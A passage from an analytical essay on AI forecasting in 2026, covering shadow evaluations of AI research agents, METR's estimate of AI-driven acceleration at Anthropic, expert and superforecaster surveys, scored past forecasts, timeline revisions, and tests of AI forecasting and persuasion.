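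The larger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to real research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

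The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgment was much worse. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents usually added caveats and carried on.

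Before the experiment, 12 of the study's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. But they were too pessimistic about the engineering. Of the 11 who answered, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and one that was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in similar ways, but developers have since released stronger models. METR's November results suggest that the weakness persists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR and that its staff considered none of them useful. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and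 on open-ended ones.

Company data also suggest that real research is harder than benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

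If real work improves as fast as the benchmarks, closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If the horizon for real work doubles only once a year, it takes five years. Naam argues that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Five months is a short record, but if the difference in growth rates lasts, it will affect the forecast far more than the gap itself.

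The best evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

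Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. AI improves through better software and more computing for training, so if computing grows at its usual rate, software must improve two to three times as fast as usual to double the overall pace. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers have been using up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

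The calculation is sensitive to σ, as the forecast for the whole economy was. If σ is 1, making researchers ten times as fast makes software progress about 3.2 times as fast. If σ is 0.5 and the amount of computing stays the same, the factor is 1.8, and no increase in researchers' speed could take it past 2. Self-improvement would then soon depend on how fast companies could add chips. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, but a twofold acceleration could still be below the ceiling.

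Anthropic's faster progress is compatible with the rejected papers. Much of AI development may consist of engineering and improving measurable scores, which agents do well, while people choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If people's judgment took up 10% of researchers' time before AI, and AI made the rest instant, researchers could work at most ten times as fast. Agents would need better judgment for the feedback to continue much beyond that. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has already built an "intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, but that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

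Even very fast self-improvement would raise output only as AI took over more of the economy's work. Suppose tasks on a computer make up half of all costs. An AI that does them perfectly and for free can double output if tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, or quadruple it if σ is 0.5. Making that AI a thousand times more intelligent would add nothing more through those tasks. To raise output further, it would have to design robots that can fix roofs and care for patients, or find ways to do without those tasks, and companies would then have to build the robots in very large numbers. A forecaster who expects self-improvement to cause explosive growth therefore needs to estimate how long these steps would take, as well as how soon AI will surpass its own researchers.

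## How forecasters have tried to identify what is distinctive about AI

No earlier technology improved itself or replaced labour across most tasks, so forecasters cannot learn from history whether AI will do either. They have instead polled experts, asked people with opposing views to write down what they agree on, reviewed one another's methods, and searched job advertisements for signs that AI is a general-purpose technology. They can also now check some of their early forecasts against what happened.

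### Asking experts which technology AI will match

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public.

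In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. A "technology of the decade" is comparable to credit cards, a "technology of the century" to electricity or the car, and a "technology of the millennium" to the printing press. The top level, the epoch, is for events such as the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and reports the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

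| AI's impact by 2040, average probability | Public, 2025 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decade or less | 57% | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
| Century | 21% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Millennium or epoch | 22% | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

The rise between the two surveys is real but small. Among people who answered both, the experts' average rose by a fifth of a level and the superforecasters' by two-fifths.

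The answers are about the size of AI's impact, but they also imply how quickly it will come. By 2040, ChatGPT will have been available for about 18 years. Electric motors still supplied only about 5% of American factory power 18 years after the first electrically driven factory machinery. An expert who expects AI to match electricity's impact by 2040 therefore expects it to do so much faster than electricity did, unless they were thinking of electricity's reputation and ignored the date.

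The panel's written reasons are more informative about what makes AI different. One expert thought AI unique because "it both augments human intelligence and will eventually surpass it". Another expected thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up, just as a surge in world shipping would make any hold-up in the Suez Canal much more costly. The same considerations dominate the growth models. The professions don't divide over them, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on most questions.

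Panels can attract people with strong views. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI's risks, compared with 14% of those invited. The results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues gave this group less weight. But the panel still measures opinion, and if all 339 experts have read the same arguments about electricity, their agreement adds little to those arguments.

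The institute also misdescribed the answers to one question. It had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, but it reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will fall just short of rapid, but expects 40% of the panel to call it rapid. She would answer 40% even though she puts the chance of rapid progress at zero. The institute corrected its description of the question and maintained that its main findings stand.

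The ninth and newest wave did not repeat the comparison with past technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts thought a catastrophe linked to AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

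### Opponents looking for a dividing test

In July 2025, a workshop brought together people who expect AI to follow the historical pattern and others who expect it to break that pattern. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* to set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

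All five accept that AI will be a fairly normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until then, someone whose task AI takes over can usually move to another task, but afterwards AI would be better at the new task too. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy such systems within a decade, the results will not be normal at all.

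This result is useful to forecasters because it limits how long a comparison with electricity can last. Someone who uses electricity's record to forecast AI's effects in 2045 is also assuming that strong AGI will not have arrived by then, and should give a probability for that assumption.

The two camps disagree about how AI could reach that point. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, which would slow it down, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will get there soon after it automates AI research. Its writers' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 when they signed the statement.

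The statement contains no test that would show which camp is right, but the five signatories call for one and say they are working on it. The closest it comes is a footnote quoting an earlier admission by Narayanan and Kapoor that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. The admission does not settle what would count as achieving it. One side might cite METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, while the other could reply that people still choose what to research.

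Some points of agreement no longer hold. All five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. AI systems have since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, though people chose most of them. The *AI 2027* writers have also moved their forecast dates much earlier.

### Separating capability from diffusion

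*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2026, reviews surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. It identifies three questions that forecasts depend on: whether current methods can produce artificial general intelligence, how fast AI would then spread through the economy, and how quickly AI's abilities would grow once AI did the research.

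People can watch the same demonstration and draw opposite conclusions because they may disagree about diffusion, which is a separate question from how soon AI will be capable. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI that can do most office work by 2030. If one thinks firms will take five years to hand over the work and the other thinks they will take thirty, they will expect a transformed economy in 2035 and 2060 respectively. A better estimate of when the AI will arrive would not narrow that 25-year gap.

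The review's main numerical illustration is weaker than it looks. In a survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The review attributes part of the gap to the need for economic deployment. But the question about full automation was when machines *could be built* to do every occupation better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone used them. Since occupations consist of tasks, the framing of the questions probably explains most of the 69-year gap. Language models drafted most of the review and people checked it, so it is worth checking its claims against the original sources before relying on them.

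The review also recommends that governments choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. Its two concrete examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both concern capability, so a government that wanted to know whether diffusion was speeding up would need other observations, such as the share of working hours that involve AI.

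### Looking for a general-purpose technology in job advertisements

Historians usually identify general-purpose technologies long after they first appear. In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) tried to identify them early. They reasoned that such a technology should appear in job advertisements across many industries, including advertisements for research jobs in the industries that use it. They compared a set of emerging technologies on this basis and found that machine learning and related data science skills were relatively likely to be general-purpose.

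Their method avoids choosing winners with hindsight, and it tests fairly directly for two of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three features: pervasive use, and further invention in the sectors that use the technology. But it only ranks recent candidates, and the one ranked first could still matter far less than electricity. The advertisements it uses also predate ChatGPT.

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, measured how quickly new technologies spread by finding phrases for them in patents and tracing those phrases through company earnings calls and job advertisements. Hiring starts in a few places and takes about 50 years to spread fully across the United States. The skills required for these jobs start high and fall over time. The places that pioneered a technology keep many of its best jobs for decades.

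Those 50 years are a poor estimate of how long AI will take to spread, because job advertisements record when employers look for special skills. A firm that wanted electric motors had to hire electricians, but an accountant can start using a chatbot without anyone mentioning it in an advertisement. If AI's distinctive feature is how little training its users need, job advertisements will be among the last places to show its spread. They are more useful for tracking the engineers who build AI into company systems, and a forecaster could check whether those jobs spread beyond Silicon Valley faster than earlier technology jobs did.

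### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own for the panel, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The table separates forecasts of what AI can do from forecasts of its effects, and adds some of the panel's figures.

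| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030; Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
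| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| **Use and social effects** | | |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work hours that involve AI | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

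The forecasters' errors shrink further down the table, from years for mathematics to months for revenue and almost nothing for the wider economy. Someone who had known the FrontierMath scores in advance and inferred a productivity boom from them would have forecast the economy less accurately than people who badly underestimated the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor, like *AI 2027*, expected such a gap between AI's capabilities and its economic effects, at least at first.

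Panellists underestimated the share of working hours spent using AI but overestimated its growth. They saw a starting figure of 2% and predicted 4%, so they expected use to double. Bick and colleagues later revised the starting figure to 4.1%, and the share rose by about 39%, to 5.7%.

The same correction affects the panel's longer forecast. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in 2030. Reaching that from 6.3% in mid-2026 requires growth of about 26% a year, a little less than the 33% a year since late 2024, so the median forecast roughly continues the recent trend. The experts disagreed widely, though, with a quarter expecting 9% or less and a quarter expecting 30% or more.

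Checking forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A predicted score of 75% by 2030 failed as soon as a model scored higher. A prediction that AI will handle half of all working hours by 2030 may be just as wrong, but nobody can show that until 2030. Todd's results for the end of 2025 are therefore fairer evidence than forecasts for 2030 that AI has already exceeded.

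*Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* reports on 38 questions from an earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so general caution about new technology can't explain both errors. The sample is small, but the results suggest that AI's capabilities have improved unusually fast compared with what informed people expect of technology in general.

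Todd explains his own errors more specifically. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the same rate of progress would raise a score from 10% to 20%, but he had intuitively expected something nearer 12%.

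People who expected very fast progress made the opposite error, at least at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. But their revenue forecast was too low. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

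### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. The table tracks those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who usually expects the fastest progress of any member.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its programmers | Late 2029 |
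| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and a strong new model from Anthropic. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) found that little had changed.

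The largest revision came less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's estimate for Anthropic. They calculate that AI alone was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

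They then made new forecasts in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, the forecast was February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match a slower pace in May.

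These results share much of their evidence, so they confirm one another less than independent results would. Most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and an error about Anthropic would affect several of them at once. METR's range for the total speed-up was also wide. When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation could be wrong. A forecaster who trusted both to some degree would bring the August dates forward by less than Lifland and colleagues did.

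The expert panel's forecasts are very far from this view. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together these imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. The panel's definition covers office work and similar jobs, and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, so a stricter definition doesn't explain the gap. The experts answered before METR published its estimate. But they had also just predicted that AI would reach 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

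The November revision is a forecast of capability and includes no date by which national productivity will rise or a given share of firms will use AI. But if it is correct, AI will reach something close to strong AGI within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed that their framework would no longer be useful in that case.

### Two predictions about the limits of AI

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that some tasks involve so much unavoidable uncertainty that people are already close to the best possible performance. If so, even an extremely intelligent AI would gain little power from these skills.

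The best test of the forecasting prediction comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

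Bots have done better against individuals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute can no longer distinguish AI's accuracy from that of skilled forecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test.

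None of this refutes the prediction as worded, though the gap between people and bots has almost vanished in a year. A tie is not meaningful outperformance, and finishing first in an open contest does not show that a bot can beat a trained team. Metaculus also asks about many subjects besides geopolitics, so a bot's overall score could hide weaker results on elections. The next few seasons will test the reasoning better than past ones have. If people are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor thought, the bots should stop improving soon after they draw level instead of pulling clearly ahead.

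The evidence on persuasion is worse for them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating is an action, whereas many studies of persuasion measure only a change of opinion.

But a donation is not clearly against the donor's interest, because she may care about the cause and be glad she gave. The prediction concerns acts that people would regard as harmful to themselves, such as giving a stranger their password or switching to a worse pension. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that, so the prediction as worded remains untested. An experiment that tested it would have to protect participants from real losses. The evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction is much stronger, because expert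 persuaders turned out to be far below the limit of what persuasion can achieve.
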